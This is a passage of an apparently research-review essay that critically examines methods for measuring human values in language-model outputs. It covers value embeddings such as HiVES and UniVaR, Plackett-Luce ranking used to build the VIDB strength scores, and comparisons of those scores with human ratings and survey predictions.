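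The size of these gains depends partly on the choice of baselines. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) built UniVaR to compare the values of different language models. They started from 87 values, wrote 4,296 questions meant to draw out a model's values, and paraphrased each question four times. They put the questions to 15 models in 25 languages and translated the answers into English so that the language of an answer would not reveal its source. The training data was about a million question-answer pairs from eight of the models.

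UniVaR is also trained with a contrastive loss, but its positive pairs are answers from the same model in the same language. Training therefore pulls together two French answers from ChatGPT even if one concerns family and the other wealth, and pushes apart two answers about family if they come from different models. Cahyawijaya and colleagues test whether UniVaR can identify which of 127 combinations of model and language produced an answer. It is correct 20.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance and 4.0% for the best general-purpose embedding. On questions that have little to do with values, such as requests for code, its accuracy drops to about 2.6%. This suggests that UniVaR captures something related to values and not just each model's writing style.

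UniVaR was never trained to put two texts about caring close together, so it unsurprisingly does this less well than HiVES. The original Qwen3 model had no value labels. HiVES learned from the same trees and stance labels that the metrics use, and Kim and colleagues don't say whether they kept the evaluation texts out of training. The results show that the training worked, but not how much the hierarchy contributed.

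### Does the hierarchy do any work?

In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues argue that flat embeddings, which ignore hierarchy, merge distinct values. Testing this would require training a model on the same texts and labels, either without the tree or with its branches shuffled. If the shuffled version did just as well on an independent task, the benefit would come from the value labels rather than from how Schwartz arranged them.

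Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, ran this kind of test on Schwartz's circle. They trained a classifier, DeBERTa-v3-base, to detect the nineteen narrower values in about 74,000 sentences. They numbered the values in order around the circle and defined the distance between values i and j as

d = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|)

so that neighbours are about 0.11 apart and the most distant values about 0.95.

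They used these distances in a training penalty for assigning probability to values far from the correct ones, and in a decoder that runs after training and chooses a sentence's labels together instead of one at a time. The decoder adds a small bonus when two chosen values are neighbours and subtracts a penalty when they are nearly opposite. The penalty is only 0.2 on the scale of the classifier's log-odds, so the decoder changes only close decisions. It changed the labels of about 2.5% of the test sentences. In one sentence about dominance, for example, it removed the false labels dependability and universalism–concern, which are on the far side of the circle.

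Yeste and Rosso then repeated both procedures with the nineteen values in a random order around the circle, and again with distances based on how often values occur together in the training data. The table gives averages over five training runs. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model predicts, and is averaged here over the nineteen values. The other two measures are errors, so lower is better.

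| Structure | F1, training penalty | Distance error, training penalty | Coherence cost, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2934 | 0.1342 | 0.5634 |
| Schwartz's order | 0.2958 | 0.1305 | 0.5480 |
| Random order | 0.2949 | 0.1273 | 0.5625 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.2945 | 0.1269 | 0.5628 |

The order of the values around the circle made no useful difference in training. The F1 scores differed by no more than the variation between runs, and a circle with the values in random order reduced the distance error at least as much as Schwartz's did. Without the random circle for comparison, the drop in distance error from 0.1342 to 0.1305 could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of Schwartz's theory.

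The decoder clearly lowered the coherence cost only when it used the true order. The difference from the random order was 0.0145, significant in all five runs. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the gain comes from Schwartz's ordering itself. But the cost is defined by Schwartz's circle. It adds up false labels on the far side of the circle, false labels near the correct value, and a measure of whether confusions fall between distant values. There is little reason to expect a decoder that follows a different circle to reduce it. F1 doesn't depend on the circle, and it barely changed, from 0.2934 to 0.2943. Yeste and Rosso also chose the decoder's settings to keep F1 close to its original level, so the experiment could not have revealed a large trade-off between coherence and accuracy.

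The training result is more relevant to HiVES, which also builds in its structure during training. A comparable test would keep the leaves and stance labels, shuffle which leaves belong to which parents, and retrain. The test would have to score both models against something other than the original tree, such as people's judgments of which texts express similar values, because metrics based on that tree would automatically favour the original model.

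Even if the true tree clearly performed best, that would only show something about which value a text expresses, not how strongly. Yeste and Rosso merge the two stance labels in their data into one, so they test only whether a value is present.

### Could HiVES still represent strength?

HiVES vectors all have length one, so any information about strength has to be in the angle. The labels don't contain that information, and the stage 1 loss discourages encoding it.

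Suppose a text about a small favour has two positives (texts with the same label) in its batch, one about holding a door and one about donating a kidney, and the other texts have almost no share of the similarity. If the two positives have equal shares, the average loss is 0.69. If the door text has 80% and the kidney text 20%, as one would expect if small favours were placed near each other, the average loss rises to 0.92. The loss is lowest when a text is equally similar to every text with its label, so training taken to its limit would give the door and kidney texts nearly the same vector.

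Real training rarely goes that far, so some information about strength could survive. The original Qwen3 model may already represent great sacrifices differently from small favours, and HiVES may keep part of that difference. Texts may also vary in their position along a value vector, with obvious support at one end, obvious opposition at the other and unclear cases between them. As with the yes/no probes discussed earlier, this variation could reflect certainty more than strength.

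Kim and colleagues don't compare HiVES positions with the strength scores in VIDB, the database of ranked texts, and nobody else seems to have published this obvious check. They come closest in an analysis of whether a prompt's relevance to a value affects steering. They used HiVES to find the prompts closest to and farthest from each value. Without steering, the models' replies to the close prompts tended to score away from neutral on that value, while replies to the distant prompts clustered around neutral. This links HiVES positions to strength scores, but it compares the position of a prompt with the score of its reply. The result could also arise simply because a question about helping people gives a model more opportunity to express benevolence than a question about parking.

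Kim and colleagues treat closeness in HiVES as relevance, both in the prompt analysis and when they build value profiles of demographic groups. For the prompt analysis, they average over value words and definitions to get the value embeddings. Closeness to such an average probably depends a good deal on topic.

Steering Qwen3-32B with HiVES vectors, using a small network to convert each vector into an input for the language model, gave only weak control over the values in its replies. This doesn't settle whether HiVES lacks information about strength, since the network may have failed to pass it on.

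Researchers could test this directly, with little effort, by embedding texts that support benevolence with HiVES and checking whether their order along the benevolence vector matches the order of their strength scores. The texts should be new, and scored in the same way as VIDB's, because VIDB draws on the same collections that HiVES was trained on. Researchers should also run the test on the original Qwen3 model. If its order matched the scores better than the HiVES order did, training on the hierarchy would have removed some of the model's information about strength.

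## Scoring strength by ranking texts against each other

The easiest way to get a strength score is to show a judge model a text and a value and ask for a number from −10 to +10. But different judges often give the same text very different numbers, so Kim and colleagues ask judges to rank texts against each other and use a statistical model to turn the rankings into scores.

### Why direct ratings fail

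Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. They had several language models score every text, reworded the prompts, and checked the results against ValueNet, one of the labelled datasets used to build HiVES.

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a text's score across models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
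| Texts whose sign differs between models | 48% | 29% |
| Change in score when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with ValueNet on stance | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with ValueNet on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking did better on every measure. A variance of 12.6 means the models' scores for a text typically spread by about 3.5 points, while a variance of 2.1 means they spread by about 1.4.

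But 29% is still a high rate for models to disagree about whether a text supports or opposes the value. Many of these texts may score close to zero, where a small change can flip the sign, but the published figures don't separate them from texts with large scores. On their project page, Kim and colleagues attribute the 48% to small changes in the prompt, but in the paper it measures disagreement between models.

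Some of the improvement may arise only because the ranking method centres scores on the average text, which removes any general leniency in a judge. Direct ratings keep that leniency, so a judge that scores every text two points higher than the other judges do adds to the variance, even if it puts the texts in the same order. A fairer test would centre each judge's direct ratings before measuring the variance.

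Centring can't explain why the order of the scores agrees better with ValueNet, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. But ValueNet's labels give only a value and a stance, not a degree, so they can be used to check whether a supporting text ranks above an opposing one, but not whether donating a kidney ranks above holding a door.

In other fields too, comparisons tend to work better than ratings, though by varying amounts. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier study of 658 reading-comprehension questions, in which ChatGPT's pairwise comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.40 with difficulty, compared with 0.18 for its direct estimates. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), switching from ratings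 to comparisons raised a single judge's agreement with people by at most about four percentage points. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing academic papers placed their scores better on the scale but did not rank the papers any better, and the advantage disappeared after the scores were corrected for placement.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues ran the most relevant independent test in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025). They asked models to score survey answers for fear of immigration, campaign advertisements for negativity, and speeches in Congress for grandstanding. When rating texts from 1 to 9, the models used a few numbers far too often. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparing texts in pairs produced better scores than these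 ratings.

However, Licht and colleagues found that a method needing only one query per text did as well or better. In this method, researchers average the numbers on the rating scale, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. If a model gives 60% to 6 and 40% to 8, its plain rating is 6 but its weighted rating is 6.8. VALUEFLOW compares ranking with plain ratings, so it does not show whether ranking would also beat weighted ones.

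### From rankings to scores

The Plackett-Luce model gives each text a latent score, θ, and assumes that texts with higher scores tend to rank higher. The documentation for *PlackettLuce*, a software package that fits the model, traces it to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, and mentions the finishing order of a race as a typical use. With only two texts, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that text i beats text j is

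P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If the two scores are equal, each text has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger text a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

For a longer list, the model treats the ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the strongest text, then the strongest of those that remain, and so on:

P(ranking) = ∏ⱼ exp(θ of the text in place j) / Σ exp(θ of every text in place j or lower)

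Suppose that holding a door, donating savings and rescuing a stranger have latent scores of 0, 1 and 2 for benevolence. The probability that the rescue ranks first is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 67%. The probability that donating savings then ranks above holding a door is 73%. Multiplying the two gives a 49% chance of the full order. Fitting the model works in the opposite direction, from the observed rankings to the scores that make them most probable.

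Counting wins would be simpler, but a text can win often because it happened to be compared with weak texts. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, win counts and Bradley-Terry scores perform almost identically when judges compare every pair, but Bradley-Terry performs slightly but consistently better when they compare only some pairs.

The model also assumes that one number per text can explain the judge's choices. Judges sometimes produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kim and colleagues argue that cycles mostly occur among texts of similar strength, so the model is right to give them similar scores. That is plausible if the cycles come from random error, but a judge might also use different criteria for different pairs. It might prefer a kidney donor to the founder of a clinic because of the personal cost, and the founder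 to a man nursing his father because more people benefit. It might then prefer the man to the donor because his care lasts for years. The three would get similar scores even if the judge gave the same answers every time. Repeating the comparisons would show which explanation is right, since random errors would vary and different criteria would produce the same cycle again.

### How VIDB is built

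For each of the 32 values, Kim and colleagues collect up to 10,000 texts. They start with texts labeled with the value, balancing those that support it with those that oppose it, and fill the remaining places with random texts. For each of Schwartz's values, random texts probably make up most of the database, because the two collections based on his theory contain about 22,000 distinct texts for twelve values. That is fewer than 2,000 per value, unless many texts have several labels.

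The judge then compares each text with 30 others drawn at random from the same pool. For each pair, it sees the value's name and definition and picks the text that supports the value more strongly. It is instructed to pick an unrelated text over one that opposes the value, so the order runs from strong opposition, through irrelevance, to strong support. The judge can't declare a tie, so it must choose even when neither text relates to the value, and these choices add noise.

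Five models rank the texts: Mistral 3.1, Phi-4, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b. At 30 comparisons per text, a full pool needs 300,000 comparisons, or 0.6% of the roughly 50 million possible pairs. Because each text also serves as an opponent for others, it appears in about 60 comparisons on average. Kim and colleagues chose these settings by checking agreement with ValueNet. Pairs did better than lists of five, and accuracy levelled off at around 30 rounds.

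They fit the model separately for each value and then rescale the latent scores:

score = 10 × (θ − average θ) / (largest distance of any text from the average)

Kim and colleagues describe this as computing a z-score, which divides by the standard deviation, and then dividing by the largest result. The second division cancels out the standard deviation, so the text farthest from the average determines the scale for the whole value. If the average latent score is 0.5 and the farthest text has 4.5, a text with 2.5 gets a score of +5. If the farthest text had 5.5 instead, the same text would get +4.

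The final step checks for implausible scores. Seven models are given each text with its score and classify the score as acceptable or not. If at least two reject it, people review the text and either accept the score or propose a different one. The final score is the average of the original score and the human one. Averaging moves the score only halfway towards the human one, so it can leave a text with the wrong sign. For example, if the rankings give a text +6 and people give it −2, its final score is +2. The reviewers also see the original score before they answer, which may pull their ratings towards it.

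### Scoring a new response

To score a response, Kim and colleagues rank it against reference texts from VIDB. In each of three rounds, Gemma 3 27B receives the response and five reference texts from different parts of the scale, and orders all six from most supportive to most opposed. They chose Gemma because, when two texts were shown in random order, it came closest to picking the first and second equally often. Gemma is also one of the five models that produced the reference scores, so its rankings aren't fully independent of the scale.

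The reference scores stay fixed, so the only unknown in the Plackett-Luce model is the response's score. Suppose someone asks a model whether it would help a neighbour move house, and it replies that it would give up its weekend to do so. For simplicity, assume the reference texts score −8, −4, 0, +4 and +8 in every round. The judge places the reply between +4 and +8 in two rounds and between 0 and +4 in the third. The table shows how probable these three rankings would be under different scores for the reply, as a share of the highest probability.

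| Possible score for the reply | Probability of the rankings, relative to the best score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| +2 | 8% |
| +4 | 87% |
| +4.6 | 100% |
| +6 | 48% |
| +8 | 2% |

The reply gets a score of about +4.6. But a score of +6 would make the rankings almost half as probable as a score of +4.6 would, so these three rounds can't distinguish well between moderately different scores. In practice, Kim and colleagues found that three rounds gave results within one point of those from a much longer procedure. This shows that the evaluator is fairly repeatable, but not that its scores are correct.

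If the reply came first in every round, the best-fitting score would be infinite, because a higher score would always make the rankings more probable. The evaluator therefore limits the score to the range of the scores of the reference texts it happened to draw. A reply more benevolent than all of them gets the same score as the most benevolent one, which might be +9 in one run and +8 in another.

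The comparison between a reply and the reference texts is also uneven, because many reference texts are short fragments, while replies in the steering experiments can run to 100 words and often include reasons. A judge might favour a reply because it states motives more fully. In the published algorithm, the judge also sees the reply without the question, so it could not place a reply such as "Yes, without hesitation". Longer replies usually restate enough of the situation to avoid this problem.

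### What zero means

The Plackett-Luce model has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every latent score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. Kim and colleagues set zero at the average score of the texts in the pool, so a text that scores zero is not necessarily neutral towards the value.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of supporting, unrelated and opposing texts, with latent scores of 3, 0 and −1.5. The average is 0.5, and the supporting texts are farthest from it, at a distance of 2.5. After rescaling, the supporting texts score +10, the opposing texts −8 and the unrelated texts −2, so an unrelated sentence about parking would count as slightly opposed to benevolence. Having equal numbers of supporting and opposing texts doesn't prevent this, because the two groups may lie at different distances from the unrelated ones.

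The random filler probably reduces the problem. If 80% of the texts were unrelated and the other two groups made up 10% each, the same latent scores would put unrelated texts at about −0.5. But with so many texts near zero, small disagreements between models would often change a text's sign, which may explain part of the 29% flip rate. Having people identify texts that are neutral towards each value, then setting zero at those texts' average score, would address the problem more directly.

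The same distance from zero may not mean the same strength on both sides either. VIDB gives "Rescuing people from concentration camps" a benevolence score of +8.5, and a text about failing to help an old lady up a score of −7.5. Few people would say the second act opposes benevolence almost as strongly as the first supports it. Kim and colleagues present these as examples on which human and model ratings agreed, so the ranking procedure may not be the only cause of the mismatch. People may also use the negative half of a scale more freely than the positive half.

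### What one point means

The gap between two latent scores measures how reliably judges put the two texts in the same order, which can differ from how much more strongly one text expresses the value. Almost any judge would say that giving £20 to charity is more generous than giving £10, so direct comparisons alone would put their scores far apart. Judges might split evenly between a woman who risks her life for a stranger and a man who spends twenty years caring for his brother, so direct comparisons alone would give those two the same score. In a large pool, comparisons with other texts would partly correct these extremes, but the unit of the scale would still depend on how consistent the judges are.

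Unreliable judges also distort the spacing. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that standard models treat all comparisons as equally reliable, although language-model judges differ in reliability. If half of the comparisons came from a good judge and half from one that answers at random, a true gap of 1 between two texts would appear as 0.47, and a true gap of 4 would appear as 1.05. The larger gap would then look only about twice the size of the smaller one instead of four times, and rescaling couldn't restore the original ratio.

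A preference for one position has a similar effect. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that a judge may give the same pair inconsistent probabilities when the order of the texts changes. Kim and colleagues swap the order, so a judge that always picks the first text doesn't favour any particular text, but its answers become noise.

The published evaluator also mixes two units. In the model that produces VIDB, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring text has a 73% chance of winning. If the farthest text is 4 units from the average, rescaling turns a gap of 1 into 2.5 points. The evaluator then puts the rescaled scores into the Plackett-Luce formula, where a gap of 2.5 means a 92% chance. It therefore treats the judge as more reliable than the original comparisons suggest.

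Adding the same constant to every latent score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but stretching the scores changes them. Kim and colleagues write that the scores are fixed only up to an affine transformation, which would wrongly allow both and make the change of units harmless.

The error may be small. In the example of the neighbour's move, using the original units would raise the reply's score from 4.6 to 4.9. If all three rounds had placed the reply between +4 and +8, its score would rise from 6.0 to 6.6. A larger error could come from the algorithm's last step, which converts the estimate to the −10 to +10 scale even though it is already on that scale. If this step repeated the earlier rescaling, it would stretch the score a second time. An implementation could easily avoid both problems, but the published algorithm doesn't specify how the units match.

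Scores can be compared only within one value because each value's scores are rescaled separately. A score of +8 means that a text lies 80% of the way from its pool's average to the pool's most extreme text. That extreme text might describe a wartime rescue for benevolence but only someone installing an alarm for security. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the scores "value-conditional".

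Because of these limits, VIDB is most reliable for ordering texts within one value, so its scores suit the test of order described earlier better than the test of spacing.

### Scoring text without ranking it

In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) take a different approach, which they call Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). A language model first divides a long text, such as a blog post, into short statements that make sense on their own, like "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that they trained for the task, then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value.

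If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the most likely stance is support or opposition, the statement gets the score

w = p(support) − p(oppose)

Otherwise, GPV leaves it unmeasured for that value. The score for a person is the average over all the statements that it did measure.

A score of zero has a clearer meaning in GPV than in VIDB because it marks the point where support and opposition are equally probable, and it doesn't depend on a pool of other texts. But the size of the score measures the model's confidence in the stance, so holding a door and donating a kidney can score the same, as with the yes/no probes described earlier.

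Averaging over many statements also captures how consistently a person's writing supports a value. Someone with nine statements at +0.9 and one at −0.9 gets 0.72, whether the nine describe small favours or great sacrifices. This consistency is closer to the importance a person gives a value, which is what Ye and colleagues set out to measure.

ValueLlama judged stance correctly for 91.5% of 200 test items about values it had not seen in training, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for the scores of whole people is weaker. Across 791 blogs, GPV's scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with the corresponding scores from an established word-counting method. Ye and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to errors in the word counts, such as treating any mention of money as a sign that the writer values power. They may be right,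 but such low correlations still provide little support for GPV.

Comparing GPV and VIDB scores on texts that clearly support a value would be useful. If the two rose together, confidence would carry some information about strength. If GPV scores stayed flat as VIDB scores rose, the two methods would be measuring different things.

### Recognising the value first

A judge can't measure how strongly a text supports benevolence if it confuses benevolence with another value. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, using 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values. They asked models to name, in order, the three values each text expressed most clearly. Across the 20 model runs with reliable output, the first answer was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the three 89.2% of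 the time.

Most of the models find the right region of Schwartz's circle more easily than the exact value. Neighbouring values accounted for 50.9% of the errors, about twice the share Chetvergov and colleagues would expect if the wrong answers were shuffled at random. Some confusions went mainly in one direction. For example, the models tended to mistake concern for everyone (universalism) for care for particular people (benevolence). They labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism.

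Some of the texts were ambiguous. Two people labelled each one independently and chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. But human disagreement explains little of the error, because the models' accuracy was still only 70.6% on the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference label. The models varied widely. The best, Gemma 4 26B, was right 85.9% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Coder 14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

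These error rates don't apply directly to VIDB. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models only the names of the values and made them choose among ten. A VIDB judge is given the definition of one value and compares two texts, which should be easier. But two models had already agreed on the Russian texts, so those texts were probably clearer than most.

The same confusion could still affect the order of texts in VIDB. If a judge treats concern for humanity as benevolence, dramatic texts about universalism will move up the benevolence scale. The rescue from concentration camps may be an example, since it scores +8.5 for benevolence but usually fits Schwartz's definition of universalism better.

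## Checks against human ratings and survey answers

Language models produce nearly all of the scores in VIDB, so if the models make the same mistake, their rankings can agree and still be wrong. To check the scores against people, Kim and colleagues asked 25 people to rate and compare texts, and tested whether profiles built from strength scores help a model predict how groups of Americans answer surveys.

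### Human scores for the same texts

The evaluators gave 2,000 ratings. For each one, they read a text and a value with its definition, then chose a number from −10 to +10. In one example, the value is stimulation and the text is about someone with a secret crush on a co-worker. The evaluators also made 1,500 judgments in which they either compared two texts or placed a text in one of six ordered windows.

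Kim and colleagues measured the average distance between these ratings and VIDB's scores, and did the same for four models that rated the texts directly.

| Source of the score | Average distance from human rating | Texts on which VIDB was closer |
|---|---|---|
| VIDB | 1.4 | – |
| Qwen3 | 2.1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.5 | 65.5% |
| Phi-4 | 4.2 | 66.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 | 4.2 | 78.7% |

VIDB came closest on average, and Phi-4 was three times as far off. But VIDB was closer than Phi-4 on only two-thirds of the texts, so Phi-4 probably did about as well as VIDB on many texts and very badly on some.

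Whether 1.4 points is a small error depends on the sample. If most of the texts had little to do with the value, as in the pools for Schwartz's values, giving every text a zero would also come close to the human ratings. Kim and colleagues don't report this baseline or separate results for texts that clearly support a value. Some VIDB scores also include corrections from human reviewers, which would reduce the error if those texts were in the sample.

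When the evaluators chose which of two texts better expresses a value, their choices matched the order of the VIDB scores 85.3% of the time. The scores differed by 6.44 points on average in pairs where people agreed with VIDB and by 2.80 points where they disagreed. A working scale should show this pattern, because texts of similar strength are harder to order. A sentence in the appendix reverses these two averages from the table, but the table is almost certainly right, since the same sentence includes the conclusion that people disagreed with VIDB mainly on ambiguous pairs.

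These figures imply an average gap of about 5.9 points across all pairs, more than a quarter of the scale. Many pairs that far apart probably contain one text that supports the value and one that opposes it, so they can be ordered by stance alone. If half of the pairs were of this kind, a procedure that used only stance could order that half correctly, order the rest at random and score 75%. If VIDB also ordered that half correctly, it would have agreed with people on only about 71% of the remaining pairs, where both texts had the same stance. Agreement on same-stance pairs is more useful for judging whether VIDB captures strength, but Kim and colleagues don't report it.

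*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes a human check that uses separate tasks for how much a sentence expresses a value and for its stance toward that value. In one task, people rank three sentences by how much each expresses a value. A sentence can express a value by violating it, as "I never went to church" does with tradition. In another task, people label the stance. Asking people to rank only sentences with the same stance would test VIDB's order directly.

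In the window task, the evaluator's placement exactly matched the human one 60.8% of the time and was within one window 86.7% of the time. Random guessing would reach about 17% and 44%. If the windows divide the scale evenly, each is 3.3 points wide and the middle two lie on opposite sides of zero, so a placement one window off can have the wrong stance.

Kim and colleagues also report an average error of 0.46 windows, which doesn't fit the other two figures. If 25.9% of placements miss by one window and 13.3% by at least two, the average has to be at least 0.53. It could be lower if errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

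### How far people agree with each other

Kim and colleagues don't report how often their evaluators agreed with one another, which limits how closely any procedure can match their choices. Suppose that two people choose the same text in 75% of pairs, and that each makes mistakes independently and equally often on every pair. A procedure that always chose the stronger text would match one person's choices only 85% of the time, so VIDB's 85.3% would be about as high as possible. If two people agreed on 95% of pairs, a perfect procedure would reach 97%, and VIDB would fall well short.

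Other studies suggest that agreement about values can be low. The people who labelled Russian texts for Chetvergov and colleagues often disagreed, but they were choosing which value a text expresses, not rating how strongly it does so.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 posts on X expressed Schwartz's nineteen values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Although the raters first completed a short training exercise and passed a test, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20.

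This figure exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. It compares the order of nineteen values within one post. Most of the values get a zero, so a small change in one rating can move a value past many others. If two people each see a single value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is slightly below zero, although they agree on the other seventeen. The calculation excludes posts in which someone sees no values.

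The distance between one person's rating and the average of the others is easier to compare with VIDB's error. Epstein and colleagues found that this distance averaged 1.1 points, or 19% of the scale, and 1.6 points, or 27%, for caring. VIDB's error of 1.4 points is 7% of its longer scale. VIDB's scores therefore seem to match people's ratings better than people's ratings match each other on a similar task. The short statements in VIDB may be easier to judge than posts from X, or the sample may have contained many easy texts. Knowing how closely Kim and colleagues' own evaluators agreed would help distinguish these explanations.

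Some of the disagreement is systematic. Epstein and colleagues found that, for eight of the nineteen values, how much a person held the value partly predicted whether they would see it in a post. They also asked each rater 25 calibration questions and used the answers to adjust a model's predictions to that person. This raised the average correlation between the predictions and the person's ratings from 0.29 to 0.33. A single strength score can therefore be accurate for an average reader but wrong for many individual readers.

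The choice of measure can also change how a model compares with people. Epstein and colleagues used rank correlation and found that GPT-4o without extra training agreed with individuals less than those individuals agreed with each other, at 0.165. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a language model on 4,503 posts from the same data with a measure that penalises large errors. The model's error relative to the average of several people was 1.45, lower than a typical person's error of 1.74.

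### People judging their own conversations

*VALUE FACES* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) asked people about conversations they had taken part in. Eighteen participants uploaded 79 chat logs, each covering one relationship or group. The system splits each log into conversations at every two-hour gap. Gemma 3 27B rates how strongly the participant demonstrates each of Schwartz's ten original values in each conversation, from 1 (acts against it) to 5, or records that there is no evidence.

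These are direct ratings, which were unstable in VALUEFLOW's tests, but averaging them over many conversations helps. Koo and colleagues had twelve models rate four of their own chat logs. Two models' ratings of the same conversation differed by 0.84 points on average, but the rank correlation between their overall profiles of a log averaged 0.81.

Before seeing any results, each participant answered up to ten questions about how much they agreed with a statement such as "I show more benevolence toward my mother than toward my manager". Each question compares the same value in two relationships, X and Y. Koo and colleagues then compared the 174 answers with the effect size that the system had calculated:

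d = (average rating with X − average rating with Y) / pooled standard deviation

Each increase of 1 in d multiplied the odds of a higher level of agreement by 1.78 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.23). A participant with a 50% chance of agreeing when d was 0 would have a 64% chance when d was 1 and a 76% chance when d was 2. Excluding neutral answers, participants chose the same direction as the system 71.2% of the time.

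The participants answered before seeing the system's explanations, so the explanations could not sway their answers. One man said that some of his results were "completely opposite" to his answers, but he couldn't dispute the results after reading the explanations and his old messages. If he had answered after reading them, his answers would have agreed more with the results, but that agreement would have been weaker evidence.

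The link between effect size and agreement is only partial evidence about strength. Koo and colleagues fit one slope to positive and negative differences together, so much of the link could come from the system getting the direction right. A stricter test would check whether larger differences bring stronger agreement when all the differences point the same way. The questions also covered only the largest significant differences for each participant, so the study provides little evidence about small ones.

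The effect size also depends on how consistent the ratings are. If someone's benevolence ratings average 4.0 with her mother and 3.5 with her manager, and the standard deviation is 0.25, d is 2. It is also 2 if the averages are 4.5 and 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1, although the difference is four times as large. People's answers are similarly ambiguous, since someone may strongly agree because the difference is large or because she is sure it exists.

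Koo and colleagues also checked whether the ratings follow Schwartz's circle. Across 5,869 conversations, the average correlation between ratings of two values fell steadily from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones. This check compares the model's ratings only with each other, not with human judgments, so it doesn't show that the ratings are right. Koo and colleagues also prompted the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory and rate all ten values together, so some of the pattern may come from what the model learned about the theory in training. As with questionnaire answers, reproducing the circle is not evidence about strength.

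The interviews show individual errors that can't be seen in the averages. One participant rejected a low universalism rating because the model had taken a joke literally. Another said that the model had mistaken his wish to finish a task for concern for the group. Participants also had important conversations by phone or in person, so some disagreements may reflect missing evidence rather than bad ratings.

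### Predicting survey answers from value profiles

OpinionQA is a collection of US survey questions with answers broken down by demographic group. Kim and colleagues used 5% of the data to build value profiles for 22 groups, then gave models these profiles and asked them to predict the groups' answers to other questions. The profiles combine the strength scores with similarities from HiVES.

For each question and value, the calculation starts with the average strength of the group's answers:

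average strength = p₁I₁ + p₂I₂ + …

Here pᵢ is the share of the group that chose answer i, and Iᵢ is that answer's strength score. The average is then multiplied by a relevance weight:

relevance = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

where cᵢ is the cosine similarity in HiVES between answer i and the value. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should spend more on poor families, and the value is benevolence. All the numbers are invented.

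| Answer | Share of group | Strength score | Similarity to benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more | 50% | +6 | 0.6 |
| About the same | 30% | +1 | 0.4 |
| Less | 20% | −4 | 0.5 |

The average strength is 3.0 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 2.5, and the relevance is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.52, so the question contributes 2.5 × 0.52 = 1.3 to the group's benevolence score. Averaging these contributions over all questions and rescaling the result gives the profile.

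This calculation loses some information about strength. A question with strong answers but little relevance (6.5 × 0.2) also contributes 1.3. A group split evenly between answers at +8 and −8 scores zero, the same as a group in which nobody cares either way.

Rescaling can change a score's sign. One of the three ways Kim and colleagues describe to rescale the profiles divides a group's score by the largest score, then averages the result with the group's rank among the groups. If the highest of the 22 groups scores 0.8 for benevolence and the lowest scores 0.6, the lowest group gets a rescaled score of about −0.08, although its answers support benevolence on average.

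Kim and colleagues score the predictions using the method from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which counts a prediction as correct if the model's most probable answer is the group's most common answer. The default prompt gives the model only the group's label, such as its religion.

| Model | Default prompt | Profile prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.6% | 59.1% | 2.5 |
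| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% | 4.5 |
| GLM-4 | 56.8% | 59.1% | 2.3 |

The gains vary by model and category. The 22 groups fall into eight categories, and with Qwen3 the profiles raised accuracy in all eight. With Phi-4, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.2% for region, from 57.5% to 56.2% for education and from 55.3% to 52.5% for income. With GLM-4, it fell from 62.5% to 58.7% for region, from 58.8% to 56.2% for education, and by about one point each for political ideology and party.

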